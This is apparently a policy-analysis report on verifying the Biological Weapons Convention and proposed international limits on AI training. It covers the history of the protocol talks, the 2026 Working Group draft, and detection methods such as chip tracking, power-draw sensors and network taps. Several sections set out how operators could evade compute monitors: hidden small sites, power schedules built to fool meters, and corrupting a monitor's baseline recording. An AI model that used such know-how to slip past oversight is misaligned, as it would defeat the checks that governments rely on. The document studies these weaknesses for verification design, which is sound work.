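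AI could help with the kind of record-checking that caught Iraq. In their March 2026 study for SIPRI, Smith and colleagues describe software that learns a laboratory's normal pattern of work and flags departures from it, such as unusual withdrawals of samples or supplies that do not match the approved work. This would amount to a continuous version of UNSCOM's audit of growth medium. They also discuss shared digital ledgers that timestamp each record and show any later change. Such a ledger would have made it harder for Iraq to "recreate" its delivery papers, though it can't show whether an entry was true when it was made.

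Screening could greatly improve the odds that inspectors visit a violator. Suppose, again as an illustration, that software examines the 10,000 sites in Mahley's argument, one of them guilty. It has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the guilty site and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones, so it flags about 100 sites in all. If inspectors visited seven of these at random, with a p of one half, they would have about a 3 per cent chance of catching the violator in a year, nearly 90 times better than without screening. But nobody has shown that software can achieve such error rates for biological weapons, and a violator who knew what the software looked for would try to evade detection. Inspectors would also need the right to visit flagged sites, declared or not, and about 100 innocent laboratories and companies would have to explain themselves.

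Smith and colleagues say that using AI to detect violations of the convention is still largely conceptual. The available data, such as scientific papers and genetic databases, are incomplete and easy to misread, and peaceful and forbidden work often look the same. The convention also has no body or agreed procedure for examining or contesting an AI system's findings. A government could dismiss an unwelcome result as a rival's propaganda, so using AI might increase disagreement. Smith and colleagues recommend using it to help human analysts, who would remain responsible for the conclusions.

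Verification software could also penalise openness. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that 74 of the 113 governments that sent in yearly returns, according to a 2025 report, kept them from the public. Software that used only public data would therefore subject the governments that had published the most to the most scrutiny. The members could give it access to the restricted returns as well, but some 75 countries had sent none, so even better AI models would have no returns from them to analyse.

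After the United States proposed an AI verification system in September 2025, Smithson wrote that even a useful one would not remove the need for inspections, which can supply concrete evidence. In Iraq, inspectors also improved the analysis of information collected from a distance. American photo analysts at first objected when UNSCOM's findings contradicted their reading of spy plane pictures, but their interpretations improved after UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, arranged for inspectors who had been inside the buildings to go through the pictures with them.

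## Why the talks did not resume and what is being negotiated in 2026

When Tóth closed the Ad Hoc Group's last session in August 2001, the convention's members were due to hold a review conference in November. They could have told the group to continue, since its 1994 mandate was still in force. But by November someone had mailed the anthrax letters, and the Bush administration had a different plan.

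### A conference suspended on its last day

President Bush set out the American alternatives on 1 November 2001. He proposed that each member pass criminal laws against work on germ weapons, make offenders easier to extradite, keep a closer watch on its own laboratories and draw up a code of conduct for scientists. He also proposed a better UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks. Apart from the UN investigations, these measures were mostly domestic. They made sense against terrorists or a rogue scientist, whom Americans feared that autumn, but were of little use against a government with a weapons programme, because it would not enforce the laws against itself.

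When the conference opened on 19 November, John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, named six countries that Washington suspected of pursuing germ weapons, including Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Over three weeks, the delegates agreed on most of a closing declaration. On the last day, 7 December, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group and its mandate and holding yearly meetings instead. European diplomats complained that their American allies had given them no warning. Tóth, who was also presiding over this conference, saw no chance of consensus in the hours left and suspended it for a year.

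In September 2002 American officials told their allies that they wanted the resumed conference only to agree to meet again in 2006. Tóth instead proposed a short plan for yearly meetings until then, and the members accepted it in November. They left the Ad Hoc Group's future undecided. The group has not met since 2001, but nobody has cancelled its mandate, and the October 2025 draft by the BWC Working Group's chairman still includes a promise not to "supersede, supplant or change it".

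### Meetings that could not negotiate

From 2003 the members met every year to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on topics chosen in advance. They discussed criminal laws and the security of dangerous microbes in 2003, disease surveillance and the response to alleged attacks in 2004, and codes of conduct in 2005. The meetings had no power to negotiate, and verification was not among the topics. They probably helped countries without laws against germ weapons to write them, but they gave members no new access to each other's laboratories.

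The 2006 review conference gave the convention its first permanent staff, an Implementation Support Unit of three people. In December 2009 the Obama administration announced that it would not try to revive the protocol either, because it had concluded that a legally binding protocol would not achieve meaningful verification. That weakens the view that the 2001 refusal was peculiar to George W. Bush and the people around him. The 2016 review conference could not even agree on a new programme of yearly talks and left the task to the 2017 meeting.

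Russia, Iran and many non-aligned countries kept calling for a legally binding agreement. This was easy while the United States was certain to refuse, so their calls are weak evidence of what inspections they would have accepted. The consensus rule also let any one member stop a negotiation from starting, and the protocol's supporters still saw little point in negotiating without the United States.

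Meanwhile, participation slowly rose in the confidence-building measures, the yearly returns that members had promised in the 1980s. The year 2021 was the first in which half of the members submitted one, 34 years after the exchange began. *Slow reading* (2025), by CBW Events, reports that the total for 2025 had reached 117 by December, the sixth record in a row. That is about 62 per cent of the membership.

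### The question reopens

American policy changed in November 2021, under President Joe Biden. Bonnie Jenkins, who then held Bolton's old post, proposed that a new group of experts look at ways to strengthen the convention, increase openness and give members more assurance that others were complying. She did not offer to bring back the protocol, but the United States was no longer refusing to discuss verification.

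In December 2022, the review conference created the Working Group. The timing was poor, since the Security Council had rejected Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories only six weeks earlier. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, later said the main achievement was breaking "a 21-year-old deadlock". The members gave the group 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. Its mandate covers seven subjects, including verification, cooperation under Article X, scientific advice and help for countries under attack. It works by consensus, so every member has a veto. The combination of a broad mandate and a veto for every member had also slowed the Ad Hoc Group.

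The BWC Working Group (2023) scheduled a discussion of verification for December 2023, and members returned to the subject in 2024. They disagreed about what "verification" meant. Some governments want to verify only that nobody is making or keeping weapons. Others want to verify compliance with "all provisions of the Convention", which would also let them check whether richer members are sharing technology as Article X requires.

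In a paper from this period, the United States was open to "familiarization visits". The term suggests tours to help outsiders understand a site, not to detect violations. If so, the United States had returned to roughly its position in the protocol talks, when it accepted visits only to promote openness.

The two sides were still arguing about scope in February 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States proposed that future talks on verification deal only with Article I, which contains the ban, and Article II, which requires members to destroy any weapons they have or divert them to peaceful use. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted Article X included, and others pointed out that Articles I and II don't contain all of the convention's prohibitions. This is a good objection, because the American wording would have left out Article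 III, which a government would break by knowingly selling equipment to a foreign weapons programme.

### A president proposes AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how the system would work. The announcement was still a notable change, because American officials had spent much of the previous thirty years avoiding the word "verification" or arguing that the treaty could not be verified. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, saw the announcement as an opportunity.

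By the following summer the idea had become more modest. The United States and Germany held a lunchtime event on AI tools during the Working Group's August 2026 session, according to the programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The two governments promised to discuss "near-term, practical applications of AI to modernize BWC implementation", and longer-term uses once the models were more mature and more useful data was available. "Implementation" includes many tasks other than verification, such as helping a small country fill in its yearly return.

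The proposal also fits poorly with what American diplomats did in the negotiations. Software needs data about laboratories, and the surest way to get it is to require every government to supply it. Yet on the opening day of the August session, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events.

### What the draft would create

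If the members adopt the Working Group's report and next year's review conference approves it, another working group, open to every member, would be set up to discuss compliance and verification. There would be no inspectors, and governments would have no new duty to declare laboratories or admit visitors.

Under the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft, this new body would develop "concrete compliance and verification measures, including possible legally-binding measures". It would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and remote checks, ways of investigating accusations, and whether to set up a permanent organisation. It would meet for perhaps 20 days a year and, again, work by consensus. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, or to a special conference if members asked for one sooner. The governments at that conference would then "decide on any further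 action".

| | Composite text of 2001 | Draft report of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of laboratories and factories | Compulsory every year | A subject for the new group to discuss |
| Visits without an accusation | Up to 120 a year | A subject for the new group to discuss |
| Investigation of a suspicious site | If a majority of the Executive Council approves | A subject for the new group to discuss |
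| Permanent staff | About 250 | Seven, up from four |

On paper, the new group would have a weaker mandate than the Ad Hoc Group, which was told in 1994 to negotiate a "legally binding instrument", because the new wording includes the word "possible". In February 2026 some delegations repeated their 2022 argument that no verification system can be effective unless it is legally binding. Others answered that a binding core could be combined with voluntary measures. After consulting the delegations, the Dutch diplomat Bastiaan Blaauw advised keeping the chairman's original wording, which left the disagreement unresolved without offending either side.

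The October draft encourages governments to test verification measures with the industries concerned and send their findings to the new group. This modest provision may turn out to be the most useful. The 2001 debate lacked such findings from American companies, but governments could have run these trials without anyone's permission throughout the past 25 years.

The draft has since changed, and the group's secretariat circulated the latest version, Rev.7, on 27 August 2026. The main change on verification at the August session was to the new group's list of topics. Delegates could not agree on two of them, so the Dutch facilitator replaced those with three that follow the wording of Article I: forbidden activities, agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. The facilitator said the aim was to avoid prescribing "too much what experts should talk about",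 according to the United Nations transcript of 21 August. Nobody objected, and Meyer, the Working Group's chairman, was pleased with the change.

The members took nearly four years to agree on most of a list of topics to discuss. But the list covers much of what the old protocol would have contained, and the members had not formally discussed most of these topics between 2001 and 2022.

### Why the last few per cent are hard

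The Working Group missed its target of finishing in 2025. Delegates spent the December session reading through the draft and had reached page 15 of 29 after four of the five days, CBW Events recorded in *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025). Meyer called an extra session for February 2026, taking a week from the session planned for August.

The secretariat colours the draft text to track progress. Green marks passages that delegations have accepted in a formal meeting, and yellow marks those they have accepted only in informal talks. The share of the draft in either colour rose from about 60 to 75 per cent in February and had reached 93.5 per cent when the August session ended.

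The figure sounds better than it is. It measures how much text is agreed, and delegates naturally agreed on the easy parts first. Even green text is provisional. Governments have accepted it *ad referendum*, which means that they are free to drop it if they cannot agree on the whole report. On 20 August Meyer predicted that some would try to reopen green passages in December, the United Nations transcript shows. Progress had also slowed. The green share rose from 90.6 per cent on the Tuesday morning of the August session to 93.1 per cent on the Friday afternoon. At that rate the rest would take about eleven more working days, and only five remained. (Diplomats do often make their real concessions in the last few hours, so the rate may not mean much.)

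The report would also create a panel of scientific advisers and a mechanism for cooperation under Article X. Besides the old dispute over transfers and sanctions, the biggest open question was how the convention's new bodies would make decisions. Russia wanted the words "by consensus" in several places, but other governments worried that this would give every member a veto over routine business. Governments also disagreed about whether the members' annual meeting could make decisions, or only the review conference, which meets every five years. Britain argued on 18 August that scientific advice would lose much of its value if the advisers' annual reports had to wait for a review conference. That seems clearly right, because biology moves so fast.

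CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August session, their ministers met and announced that they would cooperate more closely in several forums, including this one. At the session, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, Russia's delegate repeatedly declined to turn yellow passages on the scientific panel green. The delegate said Russia was prepared to do so once paragraph 16 of another part of the draft, which another delegation was holding up, was green as well. To judge by the numbering used in February, paragraph 16 was the one that mentions "possible legally-binding measures" on verification. Meyer complained that only Russia was taking this position.

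But the United States was also alone on several points. It objected, without making its reasons clear, to letting the fund for cooperation projects accept money from donors outside the convention, such as the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke on the subject wanted to allow this, and the Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute separately if the EU could not. The United States also rejected wording on gender balance and fair geographical representation among the scientific advisers, which Meyer pointed out was standard UN language. These are small matters compared with inspections, but under the consensus rule a dispute over who may serve on a panel can block the verification group too.

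By the end of the week, delegates had turned almost the entire list of verification topics green. CBW Events' report on the closing day, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), records no settlement of the argument over "legally-binding".

### The last session

Bencini spoke on the final afternoon in August, his last working day in Geneva. He was optimistic about December but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He said the members would then be back where they were in 2021, before the Working Group existed, "because we're not going to repeat what we've done here". As an ambassador who wanted an agreement, he had reason to exaggerate the consequences of failure, but CBW Events also doubted that many governments would pay for four more years of talks that might achieve nothing.

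Some delegates had begun to wonder privately whether to use a different treaty. The obvious candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no equivalent of Article X and so would spare them the argument over trade. But it bans only the use of biological weapons. Members could perhaps use it to improve investigations of alleged attacks, but it would give them no basis for asking what a factory is making.

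The Working Group's tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to strengthen the convention and noted that it still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The members' annual meeting follows on 14 December and is to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. The verification group could not meet until that conference approved it.

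## Whether AI is as hard to inspect as biology

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI model a country may build, but researchers have proposed ways to check compliance with one. Most of their proposals rely on compute, meaning the specialised chips and running time needed to train AI models (adjust them using vast amounts of data until they perform well) and operate them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the example of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it.

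Inspectors would then face the questions that made the chemical treaty a poor model for biology: how many sites could do the forbidden work, whether those sites look different from others, whether they stay in one place, and how to tell forbidden work from permitted work.

### Openness and its price

Daley summarises a general explanation of why arms control is so rare, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered in 2020. A government will accept limits only if it can detect cheating, which requires the other side to be open. But that openness can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a crisis or a war. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but no more than each state can safely allow. If exposing cheating takes more openness than that, no set of inspections will satisfy both governments, even if both would like the limits themselves.

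Biological inspections require a lot of access, because inspectors may need records and samples to learn what a fermenter is for. Companies and governments have reason to limit that access, since the same records and samples may reveal a company's best strain or a gap in a country's vaccines.

In 2023, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identified two features of a technology that affect how hard this problem is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Inspectors need more information to verify compliance when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, or how deeply the technology is part of the wider economy. If it is widely used, inspectors looking for a weapon will see much else, so a state will accept less inspection.

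A missile silo is easy to verify because a satellite can see it and the site has no other use. A fermenter is much harder, since it can produce beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and it usually stands in a factory full of unrelated secrets. A technology with only one of these two problems may still be possible to verify. For example, the same machines can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but governments can let inspectors watch enrichment plants closely because there are few of them and they do little else.

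Daley places AI somewhere between missiles and biology in how hard it is to inspect. A large data centre is easy to see from outside, but its chips may be doing commercial, scientific, intelligence and military work.

### Counting chips and buildings

The best reason to think AI is easier to inspect than biology is that a state can't multiply its advanced chips the way it can grow any amount of anthrax from one vial. Inspectors could therefore keep accounts of chips much as nuclear inspectors do of uranium.

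Inspectors would also know where to start counting chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The supply of fermenters and growth medium has no such bottleneck.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch has identified the sites that house only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked just for the largest sites.

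According to a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 such chips. These figures include data centres that do no AI work, but they probably miss many Chinese and private sites. Many more data centres have been built since.

We can rerun the detection formula used earlier for biological sites with these numbers. We assume that inspectors make 75 random visits a year worldwide, about as many as the biological protocol's transparency visits, and that a visit to the site where the violation is occurring has a 50% chance of revealing it.

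| Where the violation could be | Number of sites | Chance of discovery in a year | Chance of discovery over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 megawatts, low estimate | 335 | 11% | 45% |
| Data centres above 10 megawatts, high estimate | 1,325 | 2.8% | 13% |
| Data centres above 0.1 megawatts, low estimate | 10,000 | 0.38% | 1.9% |
| Data centres above 0.1 megawatts, high estimate | 30,000 | 0.13% | 0.6% |

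If the violation needs a large data centre, even the high estimate gives a chance of discovery about 80 times the 0.035 per cent a year that followed from Mahley's sampling argument. Inspectors might not have to sample at all. Visiting all 1,325 sites once a year would be expensive but possible, taking about 11 times as many visits as the biological protocol allowed. The chance of discovery would then be 50 per cent in one year and 97 per cent over five years.

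But an inspector who simply walks through a data centre would have much less than an even chance of detecting a violation on each visit. Racks of chips look the same whatever they are computing. AI is harder to inspect than biology in this respect, because germs leave traces. Inspectors found anthrax spores at Al Hakam's dump sites years after production had stopped, whereas a chip keeps no trace of a finished calculation unless someone has recorded it. Inspectors would need instruments or trustworthy records, and the value of their visits would depend almost entirely on how good those were.

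### How small a hidden site could be

The table also leaves out undeclared data centres, which governments can search for without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite and infrared pictures, electricity use, customs records, bank transfers and whistleblowers as ways to find them, and gives a way to evade each.

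Satellite images work well for finding data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in a test sample and missed every one below it. A site with 10,000 chips needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government tries hard to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could fully rule out its existence, even if it had 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

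How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Four proposals would cap training runs at limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 to 27 zeros). The next table gives rough estimates of how long a secret site would take to exceed each limit, assuming each hidden chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for an H100.

| Limit on one training run | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
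|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^27 operations | 800 years | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Inspecting AI can be like inspecting missiles or like inspecting germs, depending on where negotiators set the limit. To exceed the highest limit, a violator would need close to 100,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide. A violator could exceed the lowest in a month, using a building that no satellite could pick out.

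### Why the easy case may not last

Negotiators would have to lower the limit over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a fixed limit would gradually permit more capable models. If the number of chips needed for a certain ability halved every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 6,250 in four years, too few for satellites to spot reliably.

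Faster chips have a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause their most advanced work. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that secretly resumes needs less time to catch up with the frontier where work stopped, so the other has less time to notice and respond. In one example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months. That figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but any pause that lets computing power keep growing would face the same problem.

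An agreement could also try to restrict research into better AI methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance with such a restriction. Counting chips would help less with this, because researchers can test many ideas on small models, which need few chips.

Daley adds that developers can sometimes make a finished model more capable just by giving it more computing time for each question. A limit on training would not cover this.

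A finished model is a file, so its owner can copy it onto a few disks and send it abroad. That makes it much like a vial of pathogen in a freezer, except that running the model for many users still takes a lot of chips. An inspector who proves that a forbidden training run took place last month may therefore be too late to do anything about it.

Some developers have also published capable models for anyone to download and modify. Training such a model further takes far less computation than building one from scratch. One of the four proposals would therefore cap further training at 10^23 operations, but at the rate assumed above, the 100 chips in a shipping container could exceed that cap in a month.

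The case for AI being easier to inspect is therefore strong for the largest training runs and weak for almost everything else.

### Six layers of checking

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, mostly researchers at the RAND Corporation, accept that their scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They see it as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the technology spreads. They don't expect it to keep any particular ability out of reach forever.

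Under the scheme, a country or company would declare what large groups of chips it owns and what it has used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declared work produced the declared models, that those models obey the rules, that the declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that no large data centres are missing from the list. Baker and colleagues note that a sensible violator would target the weakest check, so the system is about as good as that check.

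They propose six ways of checking, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four points, so one might catch what another missed. Suppose a company declares that it used 20,000 chips for three months to train a permitted model.

The first layer uses the chips themselves. Many chips have a feature called secure boot, meant to let them run only approved basic software. That software could keep a signed log of the chip's work, which inspectors could compare with the company's declaration. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough, since researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such protections. If the flaws were in the hardware, the owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

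In the second layer, separate devices called network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between the chips. Inspectors would check whether the sample matched the declared job. The most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips.

In the third layer, inspectors would pick random stretches of the declared training and rerun them on computers that both sides had secured, to check whether the results were nearly the same. Sensors would also measure the data centre's electricity use, from which inspectors could estimate how much computing it had done. If the declared jobs accounted for only two-thirds of that computing, the company would have to explain the rest. UNSCOM audited Iraq's growth medium in much the same way.

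The other three layers rely on people. Inspectors would give staff a safe way to report violations, interview them regularly, and use what national intelligence agencies found.

Inspectors could look for hidden sites by tracking chips from the factory to the scrapheap and checking random samples of them. Manufacturers could also build chips or servers that block forbidden jobs. Both methods are hard to apply to the millions of chips that companies have already sold.

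Baker and colleagues think governments could set up the three human layers with relatively little preparation. They expect that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also admit that the scheme might miss smaller computing jobs and that training spread over thousands of consumer devices would defeat its technical layers.

### Whether someone would talk

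The verification layers that are nearly ready depend on someone revealing a secret project. OpenAI credited 287 of its people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If a secret project employed 300 people and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a project of 20 people.

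The Soviet programme is a reason not to rely on such calculations. It employed far more than 300 people, yet its first senior defector, Pasechnik, did not leave until 14 years after the convention came into force. People in a police state do not each have a 1 per cent chance of talking to foreigners, and their decisions are not independent, because they watch what happens to one another. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to do more of the work of building AI, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

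### What the tests of 2026 found

Researchers have begun to test the sensor layer. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current flowing into a chip and trained a classifier to distinguish AI training from other work. The classifier was right 97 per cent of the time on model families that were not in its training data. It detected only 48 to 88 per cent of training that was disguised in one particular way, but a second test raised that to at least 98 per cent.

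*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learns the pattern of the work an operator has declared, rather than the pattern of forbidden work, and raises an alarm at anything else. This suits a technology with many harmless uses, because inspectors do not have to foresee every way an operator might cheat. In a trial on one recent Nvidia chip, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

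These results are much better than any biological inspection has achieved, but they come from a single chip and a tiny model. If each of 10,000 chips in a data centre had a sensor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would presumably wait for many sensors to agree before acting, but Kimpson did not test groups of chips.

The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were making the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and occasionally test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

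Measuring the amount of computing is harder than recognising its type. Suppose a data centre declares 100 units of work, and each unit can legitimately use anything from 1 to 1.5 units of energy. If the meter reads 150, an inspector can't tell from the reading whether the declared work used all 150 units of energy, or used only 100 and left 50 for something secret.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much hidden work a power meter could miss on an older Nvidia chip. In the worst case, the meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 per cent because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than others.) A schedule the team designed to fool the meter hid work equal to at least 41 per cent of that capacity. The upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent if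 inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and the operator accepted every other restriction the team considered.

That is a large improvement, and it supports Baker and colleagues' idea of combining sensors with repetition. It may still not be enough for a strict agreement. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 5.9 per cent is the work of 5,900 chips. At the rate assumed earlier, that many chips could break the lowest proposed limit in about five days.

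Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and compute a short digital fingerprint of everything that passed through. Inspectors could later ask for the original data, and the operator could not substitute other data because its fingerprint would not match. The device is meant to stop anyone from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but it would not help with hidden sites. The team thinks a few engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

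### The sceptics

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* uses the Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention to argue against signing AI limits that are hard to verify. The argument is stronger for AI than it was for biological weapons, because the United States accepted a ban without verification on weapons it had already given up, whereas no major power has decided that it can do without advanced AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the convention with other security agreements and also concludes that AI's strategic value will probably make effective verification necessary for any deal. But R Street's objection applies to limits that inspectors cannot check, and they may be able to check a limit that covers only the largest training runs.

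Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that AI agreements face an obstacle before inspections become an issue, because AI has not produced the kind of shared fear that pushed both superpowers into arms control after the Cuban missile crisis. China seems to believe it can manage the risks without pausing, and it might enter talks mainly to slow the United States down. The biological protocol collapsed for largely political reasons, which gives this view some support. But governments also refuse agreements because they cannot check them, so better verification tools could make some governments more willing to agree.

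Lewis wrote in August that China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. But in September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Both are much smaller commitments than accepting inspectors would be.

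Even with good instruments, countries would have to agree on how much checking is enough. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, and neither number came from seismology. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. An AI agreement might similarly cover only the largest training runs.

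Joint experiments could at least give negotiators some agreed facts. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that included Chinese and Western researchers, reported in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026) that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing. They also discussed how the two countries could develop these methods together. There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where an international group of scientists tested ways of detecting explosions long before governments agreed on the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Their work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI is moving too fast to allow anywhere near that long.

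## Trade secrets, state secrets and export controls in AI agreements

Even if inspectors can measure what a data centre does, its owners will want to limit what else the inspectors learn. The Ad Hoc Group split over company secrets, defence secrets and trade, and all three disputes have counterparts in AI. Most practical experience concerns company secrets, because American AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them in the autumn of 2026.

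### Weights and methods

An AI company's most valuable file contains a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the file has the product, much as anyone who takes a drop of live culture from a fermenter has the production strain. The company also wants to protect its training methods, such as how it prepares data and which experiments failed. These are more like a vaccine company's process settings.

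An inspector could not steal a model's weights by looking at them. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, too much to memorise, and a company can let inspectors question a model without letting them copy it. But a training method may fit on a page, and an inspector who has understood it will still know it after leaving. Managed access had the same strength and weakness in biology, where it protected strains well but plant layouts badly.

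### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

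These terms nearly reverse the managed access in the draft biological protocol, under which hosts would mainly have controlled what visitors saw. Anthropic lets visitors see a great deal but controls how much of it they can pass on.

The first big test came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company had the right to redact "any non-public information". In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its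 findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic block a METR report entirely, but the company redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's own internal report, so they could reveal much less than evaluators with deeper access could. Those evaluators will probably face more redactions, as would treaty inspectors.

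A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was "highly commercially sensitive", but accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is a good one, because the chemical weapons organisation has held companies' secrets in confidence since 1997. However, that organisation has classification rules and trained staff to do this.

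OpenAI gave its evaluators less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details its agreement. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks to examine a handful of models and some of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI decides whether they get anything more, though Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the findings in full.

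Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

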